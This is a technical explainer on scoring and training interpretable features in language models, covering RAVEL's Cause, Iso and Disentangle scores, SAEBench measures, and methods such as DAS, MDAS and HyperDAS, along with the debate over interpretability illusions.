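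Random directions are also too weak a baseline for leading principal components, which have far more variance. A feature could outperform random directions just by copying more of the difference between two cities' activations. A fairer control would use random subspaces that account for as much of this difference as the feature does.

The other standard control replaces the whole activation. If that does not change the continent the model gives, the layer or token is probably wrong, and the failure of a smaller feature there is uninformative. If it does, it will usually change other attributes as well. On MIB's three city tasks, replacing the whole activation gave the right result in 45 to 53 percent of cases on average over layers, about the same as the 50 percent for an intervention with no effect.

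Replacing one part of an activation can change the output more than replacing the whole vector, so the whole-vector result is not an upper limit on a feature's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds approximately linearly. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole when the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the paper's example, the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output increases equally with both coordinates. Replacing the whole vector raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both prompts. Swapping along the remaining perpendicular direction would change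 the output by −0.207.

The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept better. In this example, the prompts' activations differ only along (1, 0), and a swap along that direction raises the output by exactly 1.

The whole-vector control has to use the same layer and tokens as the feature, because replacing activations across the whole prompt can give a different result. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced Pythia-410m's activations at the adjective and verb of a movie review. At two layers, this moved the output about 20 percent further than replacing the activations for the entire review, because replacing only some of them made the model combine activations from two different reviews.

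## Scoring whether only the target attribute changed

One swap between Paris and Tokyo is weak evidence about a feature, because other cities and prompts may give different results. Huang and colleagues therefore test city features on about 15,000 pairs of prompts about unseen cities and summarize the answers in three scores.

### The three scores

Suppose that a feature is meant to hold attribute A, that the base prompt is about entity E, and that the source prompt is about entity E′. Write A(E) for the value of A for E, so that continent(Paris) is Europe. The Cause score uses only base prompts about the target attribute:

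Cause(A) = share of prompts about A that the model answers with A(E′)

The Iso score uses base prompts about the other attributes. If this type of entity has k attributes, then

Iso(A) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (share of prompts about B that the model answers with B(E))

where the sum runs over every attribute B other than A. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

Disentangle(A) = ½ (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

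Averaging this over all six attributes gives the score for cities, and averaging over the five entity types gives the overall RAVEL score.

With Paris, Tokyo and two attributes, there are eight test cases.

| Target attribute | Base prompt | Source city | Expected answer | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo | Asia | Cause |
| Continent | People in Paris speak | Tokyo | French | Iso |
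| Continent | Tokyo is in the continent of | Paris | Europe | Cause |
| Continent | People in Tokyo speak | Paris | Japanese | Iso |
| Language | Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo | Europe | Iso |
| Language | People in Paris speak | Tokyo | Japanese | Cause |
| Language | Tokyo is in the continent of | Paris | Asia | Iso |
| Language | People in Tokyo speak | Paris | French | Cause |

The source sentence doesn't affect the expected answer. It can be a Wikipedia sentence about Tokyo or a prompt about any of Tokyo's attributes.

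Every base prompt appears twice, once for each target, with different expected answers. If we replace the whole activation for Paris with Tokyo's, the model completes "People in Paris speak" the same way whichever attribute is the target, so its answer can be right for only one of the two targets. An intervention that ignores the target therefore gets at most half of the cases right. This limit holds for any number of attributes, as long as the two entities differ in all of them.

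On RAVEL, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5 percent for unseen entities. By the same arithmetic, the model's answer matched neither entity in at least 19 percent of cases. The model gets about 5 percent of the prompts wrong without intervention, but the remaining cases suggest that replacing the activation sometimes stops the model from recalling one fact without transferring another.

### Scoring the city example

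In the example with three hidden axes, the language is Japanese for 80 percent of Asian cities and French for 80 percent of European ones. The target attribute is continent, and we sample pairs of cities from different continents in proportion to how often they occur. The example is symmetric, so we can assume the base city is in Europe and the source city is in Asia. The last two columns show the model's answer about the base city's language after each swap.

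| Base language | Source language | Share of pairs | Second component swapped | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Japanese | 0.64 | Japanese | Japanese |
| French | French | 0.16 | Japanese | French |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.16 | Japanese | Japanese |
| Japanese | French | 0.04 | Japanese | French |

Swapping the second component always gives "Japanese". This is correct only for the 20 percent of European cities where people speak Japanese, so the Iso score is 0.2. Replacing the whole activation gives the correct language whenever the two cities share one, so its Iso score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Both swaps always change the continent.

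| What the swap replaces | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third component | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second component | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Whole activation | 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| True continent axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier would select the second component for continent, but replacing that component scores lower than replacing the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation at least transfers a combination of continent and language that a real city has.

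The ranking by Iso score depends on which pairs we include. If we keep only the pairs whose languages differ, which are 68% of all pairs, replacing the whole activation never preserves the language, so its Iso score falls to 0. Replacing the second component preserves the language in 4% of all pairs while also meeting this condition, so its Iso score is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. Replacing the whole activation scored higher before only because some pairs already had the same language. RAVEL's formulas do not exclude such pairs, so their number is worth reporting.

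The scores also count answers without measuring how close each one was to changing. In the example, the Iso score is 1 until a direction tilts about 13 degrees from the continent axis, which is enough to change the language. Between 13 and 15 degrees the score is 0.36, and just beyond that it is 0.2. As a result, the mean difference gets the same score as the second component, although the mean difference is the better direction. A measure based on probabilities, such as the shift in log odds that Arora and colleagues used for verbs, could show the difference.

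### What the average hides

An intervention that does nothing has a perfect Iso score, and so a Disentangle score of 50 percent. On RAVEL, it would score about 48 percent, because the model gets some prompts wrong even without an intervention. The principal components that Huang and colleagues selected scored lower.

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores, so features that fail in opposite ways can get almost the same score. For the past tense of unseen verbs, the selected principal components had a Cause score of 95.3 percent and an Iso score of 4.6 percent, so they changed nearly everything about the verb. For the language of unseen cities, the selected entries of a sparse autoencoder had a Cause score of 5.0 percent and an Iso score of 91.8 percent, so they changed almost nothing. Their Disentangle scores were 50.0 and 48.4 percent, respectively.

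A third feature, a set of neurons trained to change a city's language, scored 54.3 and 42.9 percent, for an average of 48.6. It partly succeeds on both measures, but the average does not distinguish it from the other two features. A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low, would be 48 percent for the neurons and about 9 percent for each of the others. Reporting the Cause and Iso scores side by side is simpler and preserves more information.

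The Iso score is itself an average, so it can hide a complete failure on one attribute. Suppose a continent feature always changes both the continent and the language but leaves a city's other four attributes alone. Its Iso score is 0.8 and its Disentangle score is 0.9, even though it doesn't separate continent from language at all. A matrix of every target against every tested attribute would show this failure. Huang and colleagues publish such matrices for the trained methods, and in one of them, swapping a continent feature also transferred the source city's time zone 62 percent of the time.

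The matrix also helps explain a low Iso score. If the wrong answers match the source city, the feature probably carries the other attribute as well, and a smaller feature might fix this. If they match neither city, the intervention has more likely damaged the activation, and a different layer or a better reconstruction may be needed.

### When one attribute implies another

A city's country determines its continent. But if a swap changes the model's country for Paris to Japan, RAVEL still scores "Europe" as the correct continent and "Asia" as an error.

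If an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then gives its continent as "Asia", one reason to count this as an error is that the score is meant to show whether the model stores the two attributes separately. A model that has memorized Paris's continent separately could keep it when the country changes. If "Asia" were the correct answer, a feature that copied both attributes from Tokyo would score as well as one that held only the country. A fixed rule also avoids having to decide how much change to allow for each pair of attributes, which would be difficult because most pairs are linked more loosely than country and continent. For example, moving a city to Japan makes Japanese its likely language but doesn't guarantee it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the ideal result as a model that places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

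A correct feature can fail this test. Suppose the model retrieves a city's country first and derives the continent from it in a later layer. Swapping a feature that holds only the country will then change the continent too. This lowers the Iso score even though the researcher has found the right feature, and the only way to raise the score is to make the model give a country and a continent that don't match. Someone editing a fact would want the continent to change. Huang and colleagues mention two model-editing benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that account for which attributes follow from others.

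The same difficulty arises in the reverse direction. If a swap moves Paris to Asia, its country can no longer be France, but nothing determines which Asian country it should be. A scoring rule that allowed for implications would therefore have no single correct answer to check.

The size of the penalty depends on how many attributes the benchmark tests. If changing the country always changes the continent too, but nothing else, the country feature's Iso score for cities on different continents is 0.8 with RAVEL's six attributes and 0.5 with only country, continent and language. The six-attribute score can be lower if the time zone also changes, which is possible because most of RAVEL's time zone labels begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

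In MIB, Mueller and colleagues make the assumption behind the fixed rule explicit by writing down a causal model, which specifies how variables determine one another. In their model for cities, the text separately determines the country, the continent and the language, and the question determines which one to output. The country has no effect on the continent, so the expected continent stays the same after a country swap. If we added an arrow from country to continent, the expected answer would be "Asia".

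Which causal model is right is partly an empirical question about the language model. The answer "Asia" doesn't settle it, because a feature that holds both the country and the continent would also produce that answer. Repeating the swap at later layers can help distinguish the two cases. Once the model has computed the continent, changing a pure country feature should no longer affect it, whereas changing a feature that holds both should still change both. The Iso score of a trained country feature in Llama-2-7B rises between layers 8 and 16. This is consistent with the model deriving other attributes from the country between those layers, but the country and the other attributes could also just become easier to separate in later layers.

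Some pairs of attributes score low even though neither implies the other. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had difficulty separating latitude from longitude. Training could separate language from continent. For pairs where one attribute implies the other, it makes sense to report the scores separately. One could also test the country feature on cities from the same continent, where both rules give the same expected answer, but this would not show whether the feature also encodes the continent.

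### How other benchmarks measure separation

MIB combines its results into one number, called interchange intervention accuracy. Mueller and colleagues perform the same swap in the causal model and in the language model, and count how often the two outputs agree. Half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute, so

accuracy = ½ (accuracy on prompts about the target) + ½ (accuracy on the other prompts)

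The first accuracy is the Cause score, and the second is the Iso score as long as the other attributes are equally common in the prompts. MIB's measure is therefore essentially the Disentangle score. MIB's main results give only the total, so a reader cannot distinguish a feature that changes every attribute from one that changes none.

With the best method, country scored lowest of the three attributes in both models that Mueller and colleagues tested. The missing arrow from country to continent would produce this pattern. But there are also far more countries than continents, which makes it harder to get the country right.

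SAEBench contains a smaller version of RAVEL for comparing sparse autoencoders. It covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model handles best. They train a mask that selects which autoencoder entries to swap. The training set has 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for preserving the others, and the test set has another 3,000.

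The SAEBench scores are not comparable with those in the original benchmark, which used a classifier to select the entries. SAEBench measures how well a dictionary can separate attributes when the entries are well chosen, while the original also tests whether a classifier can find those entries. Each SAEBench Iso score also averages over only two other attributes.

SAEBench has two more measures of separation. Both set autoencoder entries to zero and then test linear classifiers. The first is spurious correlation removal (SCR).

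1. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and keep only the male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two professions apart. It can use profession, gender or both, because they always coincide.
3. Find the n autoencoder entries that contribute most to a separate classifier for gender, and set them to zero.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

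If the entries for gender are separate from those for profession, the classifier should now do better. The score is

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

For example, if the accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.82, and a classifier trained on profession without the bias reaches 0.95, the score is (0.82 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48.

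Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does not need such a biased dataset. Karvonen and colleagues train one classifier for each of five professions, such as accountant and dentist. They set the most relevant entries for one profession to zero and measure the accuracy of all five classifiers:

TPP = average loss of accuracy for the targeted profession − average loss for the others

If removing the entries for "accountant" lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 0.35 and the other classifiers' accuracy by 0.05, the score is 0.30. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's description of the score matches this calculation.

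Doing nothing scores 0 on both measures, which is an advantage over the Disentangle score. Both also take little compute, because they need only stored activations. But the language model never produces an answer, so a high score does not show that the model itself used the removed entries.

Autoencoders with more than 400 active entries per activation also scored unexpectedly high on RAVEL and TPP. Researchers usually prefer between 20 and 200, because fewer active entries are easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tighter limit forces several concepts into one entry. An autoencoder that scores well on separation may therefore be harder to interpret.

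### How reliable the measures are

Two autoencoders can score differently because one is better or because of chance in the evaluation. In an audit from May 2026, Chanin ran the SAEBench measures five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The autoencoder has about 65,000 entries and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be for us to be 95 percent confident that the difference is not noise.

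| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 entries removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 entries removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 entries removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 entries removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest reliable difference between two scores is 3.93 times the standard deviation. This factor multiplies √2, because both scores contain noise, by 2.78, the usual factor for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

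The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores, but it varied much less between runs than either one. Its standard deviation was 0.001, while theirs were both about 0.018. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, so they must move in almost exactly opposite directions from run to run. This is probably because each run trains a new mask, and some masks change the target more often but also change the other attributes more often.

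This makes it harder to follow the advice to report both parts. A single run can show that one autoencoder has a better Disentangle score, but the gap in Cause scores must be much larger to show that it changes the target more often. By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs per autoencoder would lower the smallest reliable difference in the Cause score to about 0.028.

The threshold of 0.004 may not apply to other autoencoders. For one with about 16,000 entries, the Disentangle score had a standard deviation of 0.003, which puts the threshold at about 0.012. Huang and colleagues report a single run for each method in the original RAVEL comparison, so the noise in those scores is unknown.

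Chanin also trained four autoencoders of deliberately different designs and scored them repeatedly during training. The Disentangle scores varied 2.6 times as much between designs as from one checkpoint to the next. For the Cause and Iso scores, the ratio was between 0.7 and 1.0, so choosing the best design from one checkpoint would be close to guessing. In a second experiment, with four similar designs and three training runs of each, a different design had the highest Cause score in every run.

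The Disentangle score rose as the autoencoders trained, but the two classifier-based measures, SCR and TPP, often fell. With 50 or more entries removed, both declined for all four designs. With 10 removed, TPP improved, but SCR still declined for two of the four. These declines could mean that training makes an autoencoder worse, or that it divides concepts among more entries, so that removing a fixed number has less effect. If the second explanation is right, SCR and TPP would still be misleading as measures of overall quality.

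To check the measures against known answers, Chanin used artificial activations, each a sum of a few directions from a list of 16,384. An autoencoder's quality is how closely its directions match the true ones. Across 35 autoencoders, SCR had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this quality when 10 entries were removed, but −0.64 when 500 were. Even with 10 removed, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect dictionary. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with 10 entries and 0.60 with 500. But with 500 entries, the correlation was higher, at 0.71, for concepts that the autoencoders were too small to be expected to learn. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

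This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, which Karvonen and colleagues found best at separating concepts, based partly on SCR and TPP. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on RAVEL, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the two discredited measures.

The artificial test could not include RAVEL, because RAVEL requires a language model to intervene on and attributes that can be queried with prompts. RAVEL's Disentangle score has low noise, so it is repeatable, but it could still be wrong.

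Chanin tested RAVEL on autoencoders that were broken on purpose. In one, the entries were active on the right texts, but their output directions had been shuffled. The Disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, while the accuracy of a classifier on the entries stayed at about 0.86. RAVEL can therefore detect a fault that such classifiers miss. However, SAEBench does not add the reconstruction error back in this test, so shuffled directions would ruin the activation even if no entries were swapped. This also explains how the score could fall below 0.5, the score for making no change. The drop is good evidence that RAVEL penalizes bad reconstruction, but little evidence that it can rank working autoencoders by how well they separate attributes.

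## Directions trained on the results of interventions

Researchers can also train a direction on the answers counted in the Cause and Iso scores, adjusting it until swaps along it have the intended effect. This takes more labels and computing time than PCA. Huang and colleagues compared PCA with five methods that use more supervision. The table lists these in order of the labels they need. The times are for one graphics card, and for 128 directions if the method learns a subspace.

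| Method | Labels needed | What training adjusts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial linear probe (RLAP) | Each entity's value of the target attribute | A subspace | 1 hour per 100 iterations |
| Binary masking (DBM) | Correct answers about the target after each swap | Which entries to swap | 35 seconds per 1,000 swaps |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | The same as for DBM | A subspace | 50 seconds per 1,000 swaps |
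| Multi-task masking (MDBM) | Correct answers about every attribute after each swap | Which entries to swap | 35 seconds per 1,000 swaps |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | The same as for MDBM | A subspace | 50 seconds per 1,000 swaps |

A sparse autoencoder takes about 100 seconds to train on 100,000 stored activations. DAS takes about 50 times as long per example because every training step runs Llama and backpropagates the error through it.

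### The adversarial probe

An ordinary probe finds one direction that predicts an attribute, but other directions may predict it too. The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for a subspace that contains all of them. A linear classifier θ learns to predict the attribute from what is left of each activation after the subspace is gone. Meanwhile, the directions W that span the subspace change to make the classifier's predictions as bad as possible:

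min over θ, max over W of Σ (error of θ on (I − WᵀW)h)

The sum runs over the training prompts, and the final subspace becomes the feature. Training does not use the language model's answers. Huang and colleagues used swaps only to choose the number of directions, between 32 and 2,048. Using 32 or 128 directions usually worked best when a linear classifier could predict the attribute well.

In the three-axis city example, RLAP with one direction finds the difference between the average activations for the two continents, (0, 2, 0.6). Removing this direction is the only way to make the averages coincide, and once they do, a linear classifier can do no better than guess. The direction tilts 17 degrees toward language, so intervening on it changes the language answer as well as the continent answer. This happens because RLAP is trained to remove everything that predicts a city's continent, which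 includes its language.

### Learning which entries to swap

Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the original entries of the activation and learns which ones to copy from the source. Each entry has a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1:

h′ᵢ = (1 − gᵢ)h_base,i + gᵢh_source,i, where gᵢ = σ(mᵢ/T)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, T falls from 0.01 to 0.0000001, which pushes nearly every gate fully open or fully closed. Training adjusts the numbers mᵢ to minimize

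−log(probability of the source entity's value) + λ(|m₁| + |m₂| + …)

The first term is the Cause loss, which is low when the swap transfers the target attribute. The second term is meant to keep the number of swapped entries small, and a λ of about 0.001 worked best. The printed penalty is an odd way to do this because it pulls each mᵢ toward zero, where the gate is half open.

A mask can also select principal components. RAVEL's PCA method selects them with a classifier, whereas the mask is trained on the model's answers. Arad and colleagues list results for Llama-3.1-8B on MIB's three city tasks, where an intervention with no effect scores 50 percent. Averaged over layers, the mask over principal components scored 62 percent for continent, 48 for country and 53 for language, while a mask over neurons scored 68, 53 and 58. Even with better selection, the components did worse than the model's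 own neurons on all three tasks. This may be because no subset of the components isolates the attribute, as in the city example.

### Learning the subspace itself

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can choose any subspace of a given size. Training works as follows.

1. Start with k perpendicular unit vectors.
2. Swap the projections of two entities' activations onto these vectors, and run the rest of the model.
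3. Compute the Cause loss from the probability of the source entity's value.
4. Calculate how a small change to each vector would change the loss, and move the vectors in the direction that lowers it, keeping them perpendicular and of length one.
5. Repeat with other pairs. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 directions gave the best Disentangle score on development data. Training adjusts 524,288 numbers for 128 directions and about 8.4 million for 2,048.

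In the city example, suppose a direction is tilted from the continent axis toward the language axis. If the tilt is less than about 32 degrees, swapping along that direction between cities on different continents always changes the continent. The mean difference (17 degrees) and the second principal component (19 degrees) are both below this limit, so counting correct continents cannot distinguish them from the continent axis.

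The Cause loss is more informative because it depends on the model's confidence. Suppose that confidence in "Asia" grows with the continent coordinate c. After a swap from an Asian city into a European one, the average of c is

cos 2t + 0.3 sin 2t

which is highest at about 8 degrees. DAS would therefore settle somewhere between 0 and 8 degrees. It would tilt toward language because Asian cities usually bring Japanese with them, and on a tilted direction that difference pushes c a little higher. The language answer survives tilts of up to 13 degrees, so DAS with one direction would succeed here, but only because the correlation between the attributes is moderate.

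The problem is worse with two directions. The plane spanned by the continent and prompt-format axes raises c to exactly 1 for every European city, and so does the plane spanned by the continent and language axes. The Cause loss is therefore the same for both planes, even though the second also copies the source city's language. A subspace with hundreds of directions can copy far more attributes without increasing the Cause loss.

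### Adding a loss for the other attributes

Multi-task DAS (MDAS) penalizes such unwanted changes directly. For every other attribute B, Huang and colleagues add an Iso loss, which is low if the model still gives the base entity's value of B after the swap:

total loss = Cause loss + average Iso loss over the other attributes

This loss favors the plane of continent and format over the plane of continent and language when training two directions, and it penalizes the tilt when training one. Suppose training starts from the second principal component, which wrongly changed the language of Paris to Japanese. Reducing the tilt from 19 to 10 degrees changes the result of the swap from (1.09, 0.23) to (1.11, −0.13), after which both answers are correct.

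Selecting among principal components could not make this correction, because it can only include or exclude each component as a whole. Training can rotate the direction by any amount, and it uses the model's answers to determine which way.

The model's answers after an intervention contain information that recorded activations may lack. Suppose that people in every Asian city in the example spoke Japanese and people in every European city spoke French. Continent and language would then always change together, and both PCA and the mean difference would return the direction (0.894, 0.447). A swap along this direction copies both attributes. No labels for these cities could separate the two axes, but MDAS still could, because a swap along the true continent axis creates an activation for an Asian city where people speak French, and the model then answers questions about that city.

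On RAVEL, the added loss raised the Iso score as intended, from 67.3 percent with DAS to 92.1 percent with MDAS for the continent of unseen cities, but the Cause score fell from 86.4 to 69.2 percent. MDAS still has the highest overall score of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared.

Multi-task DBM (MDBM) adds the same Iso loss to binary masking. It generally worked better without the penalty on the mask, because the Iso loss already discourages swapping unnecessary entries.

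### Setting the balance between effect and isolation

The total loss gives the target attribute the same weight as all the other attributes together. A researcher who cares more about changing the target can multiply the Cause loss by a constant, or include more training pairs about the target. If a share p of the pairs is about the target, the average loss per pair is

p × Cause loss + (1 − p) × average Iso loss

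Li and colleagues used this kind of sampling in May 2026 to train a language feature for cities in Llama-3.1-8B. They describe a 5 to 1 ratio between pairs about language and pairs about the other five attributes. If the ratio compares language with all five attributes together, p is 5/6, and the Cause loss counts five times as much as the Iso loss. If it compares language with each attribute separately, p is 1/2, the same balance as in the original MDAS.

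Swapping the language feature gave the right answer in only 14.3 percent of held-out cases, but it worked well between two English-speaking or two Spanish-speaking cities. When Li and colleagues tested swaps between all pairs of inputs, only about 10 percent succeeded in both directions. They conclude that MDAS isolated language only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

They report results only for a ratio of 5 to 1, so this does not show that the ratio is a bad one. MDAS also does not always fail this badly. In Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues' language feature had a Cause score of 51.7 percent on unseen cities. The uneven mix of languages in the data may matter more than the ratio. A useful experiment would be to train with several ratios on data with balanced languages and compare the Cause and Iso scores on development cities.

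### Generating the subspace with a second network

MDAS needs a separate training run for each attribute, and the researcher has to choose the token. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train a second transformer to do both jobs. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and can attend to the language model's activations for the base and source prompts. From these it computes a score for every pair of tokens, which determines where to swap, and a vector v, which determines the subspace. The method starts from a learned set of perpendicular directions and reflects them with the matrix

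H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions are still perpendicular unit vectors. The subspace has 128 dimensions.

HyperDAS averaged a Disentangle score of 84.7 percent on Llama-3-8B when it used a separate network for each of RAVEL's five entity types, compared with 76.0 percent for MDAS. For cities, HyperDAS had a Cause score of 70.8 percent and an Iso score of 93.9 percent, while MDAS had 55.8 and 77.9 percent. With a single network for all entity types, HyperDAS averaged a Disentangle score of 80.7 percent.

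HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one training pass on the country attribute. Training all 23 attributes at once takes 68 gigabytes of memory with HyperDAS and about 110 with MDAS. But MDAS can train them one at a time, which by the same figures takes only about 20 gigabytes.

HyperDAS chooses the tokens as well as the subspace, while MDAS always used the last token of the name, so the comparison does not show that HyperDAS finds better subspaces. HyperDAS selected more than one token in 53 percent of cases. For city names with three tokens, it usually read the source value from the last token but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base city. Sun and colleagues' version that treats the base and source prompts symmetrically averaged 76.9 percent, so most of the advantage over MDAS depends on treating the two prompts differently.

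A second network could also score well without finding the attribute. If its input included the question in the base prompt, and that question was about language while the target was country, the network could avoid an error by not intervening. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the part of the base prompt that reveals the question.

During training, the network may blend activations from many tokens, but at test time each base token can receive a value from only one source token. An added loss gradually discourages blending. When this loss was too strong, the network still scored almost perfectly with blended activations but failed entirely when limited to one source token per base token. The high score therefore came from the freedom to construct activations by blending.

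HyperDAS keeps some of this freedom even with both restrictions, because it computes v anew for each pair of prompts. The subspace for "country" can therefore differ between Paris and Vienna. The vectors for one attribute cluster together, but a high HyperDAS score is still weaker evidence for a single country direction than the same score with MDAS would be.

### Routes that the model does not normally use

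The main objection to all these methods is that swapping a trained subspace may change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use, because training rewards any subspace whose swap produces the right output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns a number x into the hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output from x to the source's x′, because the swap also changes the second value.

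Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". The model keeps track of which name came first, and they used DAS to find a direction for this information. They then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, in log odds, was removed by a swap along this direction. At 100 percent, the two names are equally likely on average.

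| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in a feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All values in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

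The inactive part of the feed-forward direction is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. It cannot affect the output by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the effect. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there the team removed the part of the direction that three attention heads known to copy the name cannot read. This changed the effect little.

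The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so the feed-forward result did not come from memorizing examples. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so this is strong evidence that DAS can create an effect where the model stores no relevant information.

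### The reply to the objection

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have an inactive part. In their view, a dormant route would be an interesting fact about the network.

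They also apply the removal test to the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful in the tiny network, which is the third hidden value, (0, 0, 1). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, swapping along this direction changes the output to 5. After they remove its inactive part, the swap changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject this direction.

Wu and colleagues get 1.8 because they leave the remaining active part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its original length, which is less than one. If we scale it to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But with only one output, all nonzero active parts point the same way, so the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the scaled test. Without scaling, that direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, while the faithful one keeps only 20 percent. Neither version of the test identifies the faithful direction in this network,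 so Wu and colleagues' conclusion holds despite the incorrect figure.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its hidden values swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream. The block also has 768 outputs, so the removal test can distinguish directions in GPT-2.

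Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers. The direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's average preference for the right name, but they point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also remove half of a preference. The model's preference was much stronger than in that example. Removing 46.7 percent of it reduced the average odds in favor of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large shift for one direction in one block. Makelov and colleagues add that several such components could flip the answer together.

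The criticism is more convincing for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues studied facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so its success shows little about how the model stores locations.

Much of the dispute concerns what a successful swap proves. Both sides accept that the feed-forward direction can influence the output, but the experiments do not support the claim that GPT-2 normally uses it to track the order of names. Replacing the whole feed-forward block slightly strengthened the original answer, and the swap also worked with a random block.

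RAVEL makes its swaps in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider safer because information from earlier blocks at the same token cannot bypass the swap. This safeguard is weaker when the swap is at a city name than when it is at the last token of a prompt, because attention in earlier layers may already have copied information about the city to later tokens.

### What linear maps and unseen entities can rule out

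DAS only rotates the activation before swapping coordinates. A non-linear map could find attributes that no linear subspace contains, such as positions along a curve, but it can also compute the attribute itself. For example, it could map the activation for Paris to a new coordinate with the value "Europe". After the swap changes this coordinate to "Asia", the inverse map could produce whatever activation makes the model answer "Asia". The swap would succeed even if the model had no separate representation of continent.

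Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map may be any invertible function, under fairly weak assumptions it can match any neural network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so that the map can separate them. In experiments on the task with two names, their maps matched the algorithm to language models with random weights with 100 percent accuracy. The maps also matched it to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

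As Sutter and colleagues note, restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but the restriction is itself an assumption about how the model stores information. They call the choice a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They also found that the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the language model trained, which may offer a partial guide. A good score with a simple map is therefore better evidence than the same score with a complex one.

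Non-linear methods already score higher than linear ones. In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. Compared with ordinary DAS on Llama-3.1-8B, the team's simpler version raised the average score across layers from 75 to 84 percent for continent, from 58 to 70 percent for country, and from 63 to 72 percent for language. A more flexible version, which used an extra network only during training, did about equally well. The organizers warn that such methods may learn the attribute themselves, and ask for more controls.

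Testing on unseen entities rules out the simplest kind of lookup, since a map that has memorized Paris has no stored answer for Tashkent. Linear methods also need this test, because a subspace with millions of trainable parameters can memorize a few hundred entities, as linear probes did. The MDAS feature for the year a laureate won the Nobel Prize had a Cause score of 27.4 percent on laureates seen in training but placed in new templates, and only 4.0 percent on new laureates.

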